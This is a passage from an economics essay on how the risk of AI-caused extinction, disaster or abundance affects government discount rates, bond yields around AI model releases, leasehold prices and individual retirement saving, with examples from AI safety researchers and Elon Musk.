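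Projects that protect society in a crisis, such as pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks, get a much lower starting rate of 1.5%, because their risk premium is −0.5% instead of 1%. Most of their benefit comes in a few terrible years. With η at 1.25, £1 is worth about 2.4 times as much to people whose consumption has halved. Backup payment systems for use after a failure caused by AI seem to fit this description, though departments would have to persuade the Treasury case by case.

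Both rates fall with time. For standard projects, the rate is 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% from year 31 to year 75 and 2.25% from year 76 to year 125. For protective projects, it is 1.5%, 1% and 0.75% over the same periods. These are forward rates, so each applies only to its own period. A benefit in year 40 is discounted at the first rate for 30 years and at the second for 10. Under the Green Book's old schedule, the standard rate was 3.5%, 3% and 2.5% over the same periods.

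The effect on the present value of £100 of benefit is considerable:

| Benefit arrives in | Old standard rates | New standard rates | New rates for protective projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 30 | £36 | £41 | £64 |
| Year 75 | £9 | £14 | £41 |
| Year 100 | £5 | £8 | £34 |

In year 100, a benefit from a protective project counts for more than four times as much as one from a standard project. The choice of category therefore matters far more than any plausible allowance for extinction.

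Beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom recommend replacing the discount rate with "explicit welfare analysis", which means working out directly how a project would affect people's wellbeing, because errors in the rate compound. Using 3% when the right figure is 2.5% understates a benefit by about 14% after 30 years and by nearly half after 125. They recommend the same treatment for the largest transformational projects, which may change the growth rate that the formula takes as given. Advanced AI presents the same difficulty. If officials wrote out the possible futures one by one, they could include one with no people and one with very rapid growth, both of which a single rate hides.

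Two of Freeman and Groom's smaller recommendations also affect how AI risk could enter an appraisal. They would stop officials from testing a project at several discount rates, so a department could not test how adding its own AI hazard changes the result. For projects that affect later generations, officials would instead publish the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so readers could apply their own survival probabilities.

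The Treasury posted a 19-page response on 28 October (EconoTimes, *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, 2026). Chancellor John Healey confirmed in the Budget that the headline rate would fall from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. Regular reviews are probably the most useful of these changes for AI, since the last overhaul on this scale was 25 years ago. Freeman and Groom had also asked for an earlier review whenever growth forecasts change substantially, which could easily happen within five years if AI does what its developers expect.

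### Extinction raises the rate, disasters lower it

The old formula added a point for catastrophe, while the new one subtracts half a point for disaster. Both signs can be right because the two terms describe different events.

Take a safe asset that pays one unit next year whatever happens. There is a probability p that some great event occurs during the year and permanently changes people's consumption. Write m for how much an extra unit is worth after the event, compared with what it would have been worth without it. When p is small, the rate at which people should discount the safe asset is approximately

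r = δ + ηg − p × (m − 1).

After extinction nobody can use the unit, so m is zero and the last term becomes +p, which is the hazard again. If people survive a disaster but are poorer, an extra unit is worth more to them, so m is above 1 and the rate falls. The table shows the effect of a 0.1% annual chance of each event, with η at 1.25.

| Event | Value of an extra unit afterwards (m) | Change in the discount rate, percentage points |
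| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 0 | +0.10 |
| Consumption rises tenfold | 0.06 | +0.09 |
| Consumption falls by a fifth | 1.3 | −0.03 |
| Consumption falls by half | 2.4 | −0.14 |
| Consumption falls by 90% | 17.8 | −1.7 |

Sudden abundance has almost the same effect on a discount rate as extinction. Both make money saved for the future less valuable, because people either wouldn't need it much or wouldn't be alive to want it.

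Extinction risk raises the rate on safe assets, while the risk of a survivable disaster lowers it. If the two are equally likely, their effects cancel out when the disaster would cut consumption by about 43%, and a worse disaster would lower the rate on balance. Many more experts expect survivable disasters than extinction, so I would not be surprised if AI's dangers lowered the rate overall.

The idea that rare disasters matter this much comes from a puzzle about shares. Over most of a century, American shares returned about 6 percentage points a year more than short-term government debt, far more than ordinary ups and downs in the economy could explain. In 1988, Thomas Rietz proposed that investors were allowing for a small chance of a crash much worse than any in the American record. They would then demand a high return on shares, which would do badly in such a crash, and accept a very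 low return on government debt, which would hold up better. They would also save more in case a crash came, which economists call precautionary saving, and this would help keep the return on government debt low.

Critics replied that Rietz had assumed crashes large enough to produce his result. Robert Barro answered them in 2006 by counting twentieth-century disasters, mostly wars and depressions, in many countries. He put the chance of a disaster at 1.5% to 2% a year, with falls in output per head of 15% to 64%.

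The size of the effect depends heavily on η. Barro set it at 4 in his main calculation, which makes an extra unit of consumption worth 16 times as much after consumption halves, rather than 2.4 times. Freeman and Groom give a plausible range of −1% to zero for their disaster term, with a central value of −0.5%. The formula would give that central value for a 0.36% annual chance of consumption halving, though historical falls have been a mixture of smaller and larger ones.

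The lower rate applies only to assets that still pay after the disaster. A government bond loses this advantage if the government defaults or inflation wipes out the bond's value, as happened in several of the episodes Barro counted. A disaster caused by AI might also destroy the records and payment systems that safe assets depend on.

### Why an uncertain hazard gives a falling rate

The formulas above assume that the hazard rate is known. When it is uncertain, using its average overstates the risk over a century. The planner should instead average the weights that the possible rates give to a future year. Weitzman made this argument about interest rates in a 1998 paper, and it works at least as well for hazards.

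Suppose a planner gives equal odds to an annual hazard of 0.01% and one of 1%. The chance of surviving to year t is then

S(t) = ½ exp(−0.0001t) + ½ exp(−0.01t).

The effective hazard in year t is the rate at which S(t) is shrinking at that point, as a share of its current value.

| Year | Chance of surviving until then | Chance that the hazard is 1%, given survival | Effective hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
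| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 80% | 38% | 0.38% |
| 100 | 68% | 27% | 0.28% |
| 200 | 56% | 12% | 0.13% |
| 500 | 48% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

The true hazard is constant in this example. The effective rate falls only because each year of survival makes the higher hazard less likely, and a planner can allow for that today. Using the initial 0.5% for the whole century would undervalue anything in year 100 by about a ninth.

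In 2004, Christian Gollier objected to Weitzman's version for interest rates, pointing out that averaging future values instead of present values makes the rate rise with time. Economists spent years reconciling the two answers. This problem doesn't arise for hazards because S(t) is an ordinary probability, and there is only one correct way to average it.

The discount rate falls over time if the hazard is constant but its size is uncertain. It need not fall if the hazard itself changes. Someone who thinks that dangerous systems are 15 years away should use a low hazard now, a higher one when those systems arrive, and perhaps a low one again afterwards.

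The official British schedule falls for a related reason, which is uncertainty about long-run growth rather than extinction. Freeman and Groom found that ordinary fluctuations in British consumption were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline, but that the possibility of growth settling at a permanently lower level does. People in 2126 would then be poorer than expected and would value extra consumption more, so the low-growth futures dominate the average. This lowers the risk-free rate by 0.75 points over a century and little more after that. AI could make this estimate too high or too low, because no growth regime since 1830 included machines that do most of the work.

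### What the hazard does to Alphabet's 100-year bond

In February 2026 Alphabet sold £1 billion of bonds that mature in 2126. For each £100 of face value, a holder receives a coupon of £6.125 a year for a century and then the £100 back. Investors bought the bonds at a yield of 6.05%.

A hundred-year loan to an AI company is less exposed to the end of the world than its length suggests, because most of its value comes from payments due within the working life of someone now in their thirties. At a yield of 6.05%, and treating the coupons as annual, only about 17% of the value comes from payments after year 30, and about 5% from payments after year 50. The £100 due in 2126 is worth 28p today.

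An added risk of extinction therefore lowers the price by less than you would expect from the maturity date. The next table shows each payment multiplied by the probability that someone is alive to collect it.

| Added hazard | Chance of extinction over the century | Fall in the bond's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% every year | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.53% a year for 20 years, then zero | 10% | 6% |
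| 1% every year | 63% | 15% |

The first two rows have almost the same risk over the century, but the early risk costs the bondholder more than three times as much because it threatens the payments that make up most of the bond's value. Even so, a quarter-percentage-point rise in the yield would cut the price by about 4%, and bond investors routinely see moves of that size.

The loss in the first row is small because the yield is high. At a hazard of 0.1%, a single payment due in year 100 loses 9.5% of its value whatever the interest rate, and an endless income discounted at a real rate of 2% loses nearly 5%. An endowment that uses a low discount rate and cares about its distant beneficiaries therefore has more reason to think about the hazard than a buyer of Alphabet's bond.

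Default and inflation are more pressing worries for the bondholder. Alphabet might fail to pay at some point in a hundred years, and inflation would erode the coupons, which are fixed in pounds. One extra percentage point of inflation every year would cut the bond's real value by about 15%, as much as a 1% annual chance of extinction would.

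## What market prices say about the risk

A risk of extinction lowers the price of a long bond, so one could try to estimate the risk from the price. The price of a 30-year government bond combines the views of many investors with money at stake. If most of them thought that AI was about to end the world or make everyone rich, long-term interest rates should reflect it.

### Why doom and abundance should both raise interest rates

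*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) starts from the premise that people have less reason to save if they expect to be either dead or far richer. If enough investors held either belief, long-term real interest rates would rise, because fewer people would want to lend and borrowers would have to offer them more.

The economists quantify this with the Ramsey rule. If pure time preference is 1% and η (how fast extra consumption loses value) is 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, close to what rich countries pay. Growth of 30% a year, the economists' benchmark for transformative AI that goes well, implies a rate of 31%.

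Share prices are harder to interpret. Fast growth would raise companies' future profits, but the higher interest rates that came with it would reduce what those profits are worth today, and extinction would wipe them out. Interest rates are a clearer signal because the prospect of either outcome would raise them, but this also means nobody could tell from a high rate which outcome investors had in mind.

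The argument depends on growth making an extra pound less valuable, but it might not. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". One such complication, discussed by Chow and colleagues, is that AI might keep inventing new things worth buying, so that rich people would want more money as much as poor people do. Another is that people might care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', in which case growth that lifted everyone equally would leave them as keen to save as before. In both cases the prospect of explosive growth would not change real rates, but the prospect of extinction would still raise them.

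Uncertainty about growth lowers the real rate because people save more as a precaution. If growth follows a bell curve and η is 1, the reduction is half the variance of growth. Raising expected growth from 2% to 10% would add 8 percentage points to the real rate, and the standard deviation of yearly growth would have to be about 40 percentage points to cancel that increase. Ordinary uncertainty is much smaller. A small chance of a severe but survivable disaster could lower the rate much more than ordinary uncertainty does, for the same reason that it lowers a government's discount rate.

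### What the record shows about growth and interest rates

Several earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues think this is partly due to poor measurement. Most government bonds do not protect against inflation, so economists have to estimate real rates by subtracting the inflation that investors expect, which they often extrapolate from past inflation. In September 2023, when American inflation was falling quickly, that method would have given expected inflation of 3.7% for the year ahead, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage point is large when the real rate itself is only about 2%.

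Chow and colleagues avoided the problem in two ways. They used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, with data from 1985 for Britain and 1999 for the United States. For a wider sample of 89 countries, they took the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation predictions and an estimate of the risk that the government would default. Real rates were higher when expected growth was higher, and the two tended to change together. To check that expected growth was the cause, they looked at changes in it that came from news about patents, and found the same link.

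The July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), which summarises the latest version of the paper (June 2026), still finds that medium-term real rates rise with both expected growth and the growth that follows.

This is good evidence about countries that grow at ordinary rates. No country has expected 30% growth for decades, so applying the result to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data. Extinction has no comparable record, so that half of the argument rests on theory and on research into how the risk of death affects saving.

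### From interest rates to a forecast

In an online essay published in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used the argument to make a forecast. The 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and they noted that the British 50-year real rate was −2.4% in autumn 2021, which means that investors were willing to lose money after inflation for half a century. They concluded that either markets were right and transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that real rates would rise.

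Halperin has since made a more cautious claim. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, he put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. He thought markets were not expecting growth of around 30% within five or ten years, and perhaps not within 20. Growth of 5% would be astounding by recent standards, but he said it would be hard to detect from interest rates.

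Even the cautious version rules out less than it seems to. If p is the chance that people will be either extinct or immensely rich in 30 years, that chance lowers the price of a bond that pays out in 30 years by about the fraction p and raises its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − p)/30.

| Chance of extinction or vast abundance within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real yield, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
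| 5% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

A real yield of 2.75% is very hard to reconcile with investors being 90% sure of such an outcome, but they could easily believe in a 10% chance. The American yield rose by 1.15 points between the end of 2022 and March 2026. If AI were the only reason, the formula would imply a chance of about 29%, but other factors almost certainly contributed. Halperin attributes most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy, and thinks technology companies' borrowing to build data centres is probably also pushing rates up.

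### Whether investors would act on such a belief

Interest rates can reflect investors' beliefs only if those beliefs change what investors do. One objection is that a trader who expects extinction and bets on rising rates makes money only if other investors come to share the fear while there is still time to spend the winnings. Chow and colleagues' argument does not depend on speculation, because people who expect to die soon have a reason to save less whether or not they trade. This reply is fair if many people expect extinction. But a few well-informed traders can move a price a long way when they can profit from doing so, and can hardly move it by running down their own savings. Interest rates are therefore likely to reflect a minority's expectations of fast growth better than its fear of extinction.

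A second objection is that professional investors do not look far enough ahead. Many fund managers would lose their jobs if they held a losing position for ten years, even if they were eventually proved right. Pension funds and insurers buy many of the longest bonds, often to match the pensions and annuities they have promised, whatever they think about AI. Halperin replies that much of the value of shares comes from payments 10 or 20 years away, so investors have to think about the distant future. He points to February 2026, when the research firm Citrini published an essay that imagined AI wrecking the economy by June 2028, and share prices apparently fell in response. The episode suggests that investors consider the future, but since Halperin himself was not convinced that the essay's economics made sense, it does not show that they predict it accurately.

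Chow and colleagues also argue that even if households did not look ahead at all, interest rates would still adjust as long as investors in financial markets could see what was coming.

The third objection is that people who expect doomsday do not borrow heavily. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% would still have to repay the loan if humanity survives. But the theory only requires people to save a little less, which is enough to raise rates. It is unclear whether people do even that, since some of the AI safety workers in Mint's report were saving more than before.

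Some critics accept that markets contain information about AI but would look for it in share prices instead of interest rates. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* pointed out that Chow and colleagues had projected a long-term cumulative return of 162% for people who bet correctly on rising rates, while shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had gained about 161% in less than a year. Nvidia was the better investment, but its shares would also have risen if investors expected only strong demand for chips, so the gain is weak evidence that they expected AI to transform the economy.

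### How bond yields moved when new models came out

Interest rates depend on so many things that the effect of AI is hard to isolate. Andrews and Farboodi instead looked at how US government bond yields changed around major AI model releases. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

Yields fell around the releases, although they should have risen if the releases made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. The average fall was more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outside testers had early access to some of the models, which might explain part of this early start, but in one documented case that access began only seven days before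 the release.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about AI progress from bad, using forecasts from Metaculus, a site where people predict when the first general AI system will appear. The median predicted date moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Most of the fall in yields came around the 17 good-news releases.

With so few events, the pattern could be a coincidence, so the economists tested for this in several ways. In one test, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same year, 5,000 times, and counted how often the random dates produced an equally extreme result. In another, they kept the dates and shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table gives the probability of such an extreme result if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

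| Releases | Trading days either side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| 17 with good news | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 17 with good news | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with bad news | 15 | 98% | 100% |
| 13 with bad news | 30 | 74% | 100% |

Researchers usually want a figure below 5%, so the evidence is fairly strong for good news over the shorter period and weak over the longer one. A third test gave a similar result. In the shorter period, the releases that brought the Metaculus date forward most also tended to have the largest falls in yields, but this link was not statistically significant over the longer period.

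The result also held up in several checks. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse four days before GPT-4 came out could have moved yields by itself, so one check left out the GPT-4 date. Leaving out that date or any other single date made little difference, but without certain pairs or trios of dates, the falls were no longer statistically significant. The effect on long bonds remained after allowing for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. I find the pattern convincing enough to need an explanation, though 17 events are a small basis for one.

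### What the falling yields might mean

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the falls with a simple model in which one typical investor owns everything. The interest rates that inflation-protected bonds imply for periods more than ten years away fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with other dates. The model allows two main explanations. Investors may have lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points, which has twice that effect on interest rates if η is 2. Or they may have lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an economy without scarcity, by 0.098 points. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered yields more at longer horizons, but the economists found no sign of that.

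Both explanations are hard to believe. The first implies that expected yearly growth fell by a total of 1.47 percentage points over 30 releases, which would remove most of the growth Americans are used to. It would also be strange for good news about AI progress to make people expect less growth. The second implies that the yearly probability of extinction or abundance fell by a total of 2.93 percentage points over the same releases. Unless other news kept pushing that probability back up, it must have started at 2.93% a year or more, which comes to at least about 95% over a century. Few investors can have believed that in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible and look for alternatives.

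One alternative drops the assumption that everyone shares in the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University. In his model, AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds gain little or lose their wages. Those people then want to save more in safe assets, so the safe interest rate falls to almost zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. The economist Scott Sumner doubts models of this kind and calls their assumptions about income distribution implausible.

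*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had earlier described a force that works the other way. In the paper, each household's share of future AI labour depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. People therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates. The newsletter Blockworks noted that the two papers reach opposite and equally dramatic conclusions. The papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about who will own the machines, but they show that economic theory alone cannot settle whether the approach of transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates.

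Another explanation for lower yields is that wealthy households save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes them richer, demand for safe assets will rise. Yields would then fall even if everyone expected to consume more. Faster growth could also lower yields by improving the American government's finances and making its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against this last explanation, since the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

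*Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the asset manager PIMCO, uses a model from the Federal Reserve's staff to divide the falls in long-term yields into two parts. About half of the fall comes from the term premium, the extra return that investors want for holding long bonds instead of a series of short ones. A lower term premium fits the idea that AI news makes people want safe long-term assets, but it is not evidence of a change in expected growth.

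None of these explanations accounts for why yields didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been very bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability that an AI with human-level intelligence would exist before 2040 rose slightly on average even around the 13 disappointing releases.

All the main models in Andrews and Farboodi's list are closed, meaning their developers keep control of the software. Andrews and Farboodi report that Daniel Björkegren (2026) also found falling yields around closed releases, but rising yields around releases of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's account of why closed ones lower rates. That is only a guess, and DeepSeek and Meta made most of the prominent open releases, so the difference could have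 more to do with those companies than with openness.

### Why no price can isolate extinction

The price of any asset is the average, over all possible futures, of what it pays multiplied by the stochastic discount factor M. M is zero after extinction, so futures in which humanity is extinct by the payment date add nothing to the price. Suppose an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one both pay out in 30 years. If extinction were impossible, they would cost 50p and 40p. With a 10% chance of extinction before then, and everything else the same, they cost 45p and 36p. Both prices fall by 10%, so the first bond still costs 1.25 times as much as the second.

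The same is true of any two assets that pay at the same date. For assets with prices V₁ and V₂ and payments Y₁ and Y₂,

V₁/V₂ = E[M × Y₁ | M > 0] / E[M × Y₂ | M > 0],

where the right-hand side includes only futures in which money still has value. The probability of extinction appears in both prices and cancels out. This removes the method that investors normally use to measure a risk, which is to compare an asset that suffers from it with one that does not. The gap between the yields on a shaky company's bond and a government's gives an idea of how likely the company is to default, but there is no asset that keeps its value when humanity dies out.

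Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary American government bonds with inflation-protected ones of the same maturity, and found that the ratio of their prices rose around model releases, most clearly for long maturities. Changes in the chance of extinction or of a world without scarcity would not move this ratio, so they cannot explain all of the movement in yields. Investors may also have begun to expect lower inflation.

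That leaves the overall level of interest rates. To infer extinction risk from it, a planner would have to subtract every other influence on rates. The following calculation illustrates why this fails and is not an estimate of the risk. In June 2026 a 30-year inflation-linked British government bond had a real yield of about 2.2%. The formula in the Green Book review gives a risk-free rate of 1.875% without any allowance for extinction. If the whole difference, about 0.3% a year, were the market's estimate of the hazard, the implied chance of extinction would be about 9% over 30 years and, if the hazard stayed the same, 26% over a century.

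But raising the growth forecast from 1.5% to 1.75% adds about 0.31 percentage points to the formula's rate, because η is 1.25, and this removes nearly all of the implied hazard. The allowance for economic disasters matters even more. At one end of the range Freeman and Groom consider plausible for it, the implied hazard is 0.8% a year, which would make extinction more likely than not within a century. At the other end, the implied hazard is negative, which is impossible. A 10% risk spread evenly over the century would add only about 0.1 points to the yield, and no one knows the other components that precisely.

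### Leaseholds and the value of the next century

Government bonds rarely last longer than 50 years, but property can. In Britain and Singapore, some buyers own their homes outright as freeholds, while others buy leaseholds, which last for a fixed period of 99 to 999 years. A freehold and a 100-year leasehold on identical flats provide the same thing for the first century, so the difference in price is what buyers pay today for everything after that.

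Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel measured this difference in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), using sales up to 2013. After adjusting for the homes' size, location and other features, they found that 100-year leaseholds sold for at least 10% less than freeholds. From this they calculated that buyers discounted benefits a century away at less than 2.6% a year. If buyers had been certain that nobody would be alive in a hundred years, the two kinds of home would have sold for the same price.

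This comparison avoids the problem with the two bonds, because the homes provide benefits at different dates and the risk of extinction does not cancel out. But it is still too imprecise to measure that risk. Suppose 15% of a freehold's value comes after year 100, which corresponds to discounting at 1.9% a year after allowing for rising rents. An extra extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 10% over the century, would reduce that share to 13.5%. A buyer would barely notice the change, and a slightly lower forecast for rents would have the same effect.

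Most buyers also expect to sell within a decade or two, so they care about what the next buyer will pay and may never think about 2126. The sales in the study ended nine years before ChatGPT appeared. Repeating the study with recent sales could show whether the gap has narrowed, but a law Parliament passed in 2024 to make leases cheaper to extend could narrow it even if buyers knew nothing about AI risk.

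## How much one person should save, and what to hold

Savers can't get a usable estimate of extinction risk from market prices, so they have to make their own. Money saved today helps its owner only in futures where they are alive and money still buys something they need. The less likely those futures are, the stronger the case for spending now. But savers also have to consider how badly they would need the money in those futures, which AI could also change.

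### Saving over two periods

Suppose someone earns 100 now and will earn y later, when they may have retired or lost their job. They save an amount S, which earns no interest, so they consume 100 − S now and y + S later. Wellbeing in each period is the natural logarithm of consumption (the case where η is 1). The survival probability s is the chance that the second period happens at all. The person chooses S to make

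ln(100 − S) + s × ln(y + S)

as large as possible. At the best choice, one more unit of saving costs as much wellbeing now as it adds later on average, so 1/(100 − S) = s/(y + S). Solving for S gives

S = (100s − y)/(1 + s).

When the result is negative, the person would like to borrow against later income. The table shows zero in those cases.

| Survival probability (s) | Saving if later income is 40 | Saving if later income is 10 |
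| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 30 | 45 |
| 85% | 24 | 41 |
| 50% | 7 | 27 |
| 30% | 0 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Someone who earns 100 now, will earn 40 later and is sure to survive saves 30, which leaves 70 to spend in each period. A 15% chance of extinction reduces their saving to 24. If they also expect AI to take their job and cut their later income to 10, they save 41. Even a 24% chance of that job loss, with the same extinction risk, is enough to bring saving back to 30.

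A chance of abundance reduces saving. Suppose a person faces a 15% chance of extinction, a 15% chance that later income will be 1,000, and a 70% chance that it will be 40. They would save 18. They would save almost the same amount if the chance of extinction were 30% and there were no chance of abundance, because an extra unit is worth so little to someone who already has 1,000. If later income in the 70% case were 10 instead of 40, they would save about 36.

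More cautious people react less to extinction risk. If η is 2, the square root of s replaces s in the formula, and a person with a 15% chance of extinction and a later income of 40 saves 27 instead of 24. With η at 1, the same person would save 35 instead of 24 if savings doubled in value before the second period. A commenter in *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that some people suggest saving more than usual if transformative AI is near, because share prices do not yet reflect it. That argument works only if share prices really do fail to reflect it.

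### Six researchers and their own savings

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety specialists how likely they thought a catastrophe was and what they were doing with their money. The table combines the accounts in Mint and in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα (*Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;*, 2026).

| Researcher | Estimate of the risk from AI | Own finances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Pays as much as possible into retirement accounts |
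| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Plans for retirement much as he would anyway |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Above 50% chance of extinction within a decade | Has paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Above 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time on retirement planning |
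| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over the next few decades | Saves more, partly in shares of AI infrastructure companies |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Considers extinction possible, with no figure reported | Keeps a conservative strategy and has not changed it |

The most pessimistic of the six saves as much as he can, so the size of the risk does not determine what people do. Business Insider warned that the six may not represent AI researchers in general and that their choices are not recommendations.

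Yampolskiy's reason for saving is that a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and he would rather not be poor if he survives. In the model, this justifies very little saving. With s at 0.1% and no later income, a person saves 0.1 out of 100. If they expect even a small pension, they save nothing.

Yampolskiy's behaviour is easier to defend than the reason he gives. His estimate covers a century, and he will presumably want to retire much sooner. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, the chance of surviving the next 20 years would be about 25%, and someone with no later income would save 20. His estimate also applies only if humanity doesn't change course, and it might. A very cautious person, with η at 4, would save 15 even if the chance of survival were only 0.1%.

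Gleave's reasoning fits the model best. He fears that superintelligent AI could eliminate many jobs and make his future income uncertain. The example in which expected job loss raises saving from 24 to 41 uses his 15% estimate.

Mowshowitz saves more than the model would suggest. In the model, a person with a 30% chance of survival saves nothing if their later income is 40, and 15 if it is 10. Mowshowitz says that financial preparation gives him and his family security and peace of mind. The model leaves out peace of mind, which has value even if retirement never comes because people enjoy it in the present.

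In the model, a person with a later income of 40 still saves 7 at a 50% extinction risk, and stops saving only when the risk reaches 60%. With a later income of 10, the risk has to reach 90%. Soares's estimate is "above 50%" and covers only the next decade, so his estimate of the risk before retirement could be high enough to justify stopping under the model. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* quotes him as saying, "I just don't expect the world to be around". Soares has stopped paying into an account he still has from his time at Google, but he may have other savings.

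Krueger has turned down what he calls huge financial incentives to work for technology companies and has decided not to have children. Both decisions probably affect his finances more than ignoring his pension does. Kirsch worries mainly about an AI disaster on the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic, which he thinks is quite likely within five years without adequate precautions. Most people would survive such a disaster and might need their savings during it. He understands why some colleagues have stopped saving but would not recommend it, because the future is so uncertain and people can still influence it.

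### Musk's case for not saving

Musk has a more optimistic reason to stop saving. In January 2026 he told a podcast audience not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He expects AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and AI and robots to produce so much that everyone will have enough income to buy whatever they want. He later repeated on X that saving for the distant future is pointless.

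Business Insider put the January claim to seven specialists, all of whom rejected the idea that people should give up saving. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) summarises their objections. Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College questioned Musk's timing and cited doubts about Social Security's long-term funding. His colleague Alicia Munnell said people still need both retirement benefits and savings to maintain their living standards. Kristin Pugh, a private wealth manager, noted that the productivity gains from earlier technologies were not shared evenly. Ekaterina Abramova of London Business School argued that general prosperity would require governments to redistribute what AI produces.

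Abramova's objection is the most important because it would hold even if Musk were right about the technology. A person who lost their job and received no share of the output would later have an income closer to 10 than to 1,000. The economist Olivia Mitchell accepts that AI could raise productivity and lower costs, but she considers Musk's advice risky (Pension Research Council, *Why Optimism Isn’t a Retirement Strategy*, 2026). Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, also rejects the advice, despite being optimistic about AI and holding shares in an index fund.

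In the model, a person stops saving only if they are very confident of abundance. The chance of abundance has to exceed about 60% if their later income would otherwise be 40, and about 90% if it would otherwise be 10. Musk may be that confident, but he admits he is more optimistic than most people.

Many people also need savings long before they retire. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had saved enough to cover three months of expenses. If someone without those savings lost their job in 2028, abundance that arrived in 2040 would come too late to help.

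### What a saver could regret

A saver who distrusts all of these probabilities can compare how much they would lose if each choice turned out to be wrong. The next table does this for someone who earns 100 now and can save nothing, 15 or 30. Later income is 10 in a survivable disaster, 1,000 in abundance and 40 if AI brings only ordinary technical change.

With logarithmic utility, the product of consumption in the two periods ranks the choices within a single future. In the ordinary future, saving 30 gives 70 × 70 = 4,900, while saving nothing gives 100 × 40 = 4,000, or 18% less. The regret from saving nothing is therefore 18%, equivalent to losing that share of one period's consumption. In extinction, only first-period consumption counts.

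| Outcome | Regret from saving nothing | Regret from saving 15 | Regret from saving 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Survivable disaster | 64% | 24% | 0% |
| Abundance | 0% | 14% | 28% |
| Ordinary technical change | 18% | 5% | 0% |

The worst mistake is to reach a survivable disaster with no savings. Saving 30 when it turns out to be unnecessary produces less than half as much regret. Minimax regret would favour saving 15, which never produces a regret above 24%.

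A planner willing to use probabilities can instead average the wellbeing from each choice. Measured in logarithms, the loss of wellbeing from reaching the disaster without savings is about three times the loss from saving 30 needlessly before extinction or abundance. So saving 30 is better than saving nothing whenever the disaster is at least about a third as likely as extinction and abundance combined. Including the ordinary future strengthens the case for saving.

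The table assumes that savings survive the disaster. If the disaster also destroyed half of the 30, the person who saved would have 25 to spend later instead of 40. They would still be much better off than someone with only 10. If it destroyed everything, they would have been better off spending the money beforehand.

### Getting the money out early

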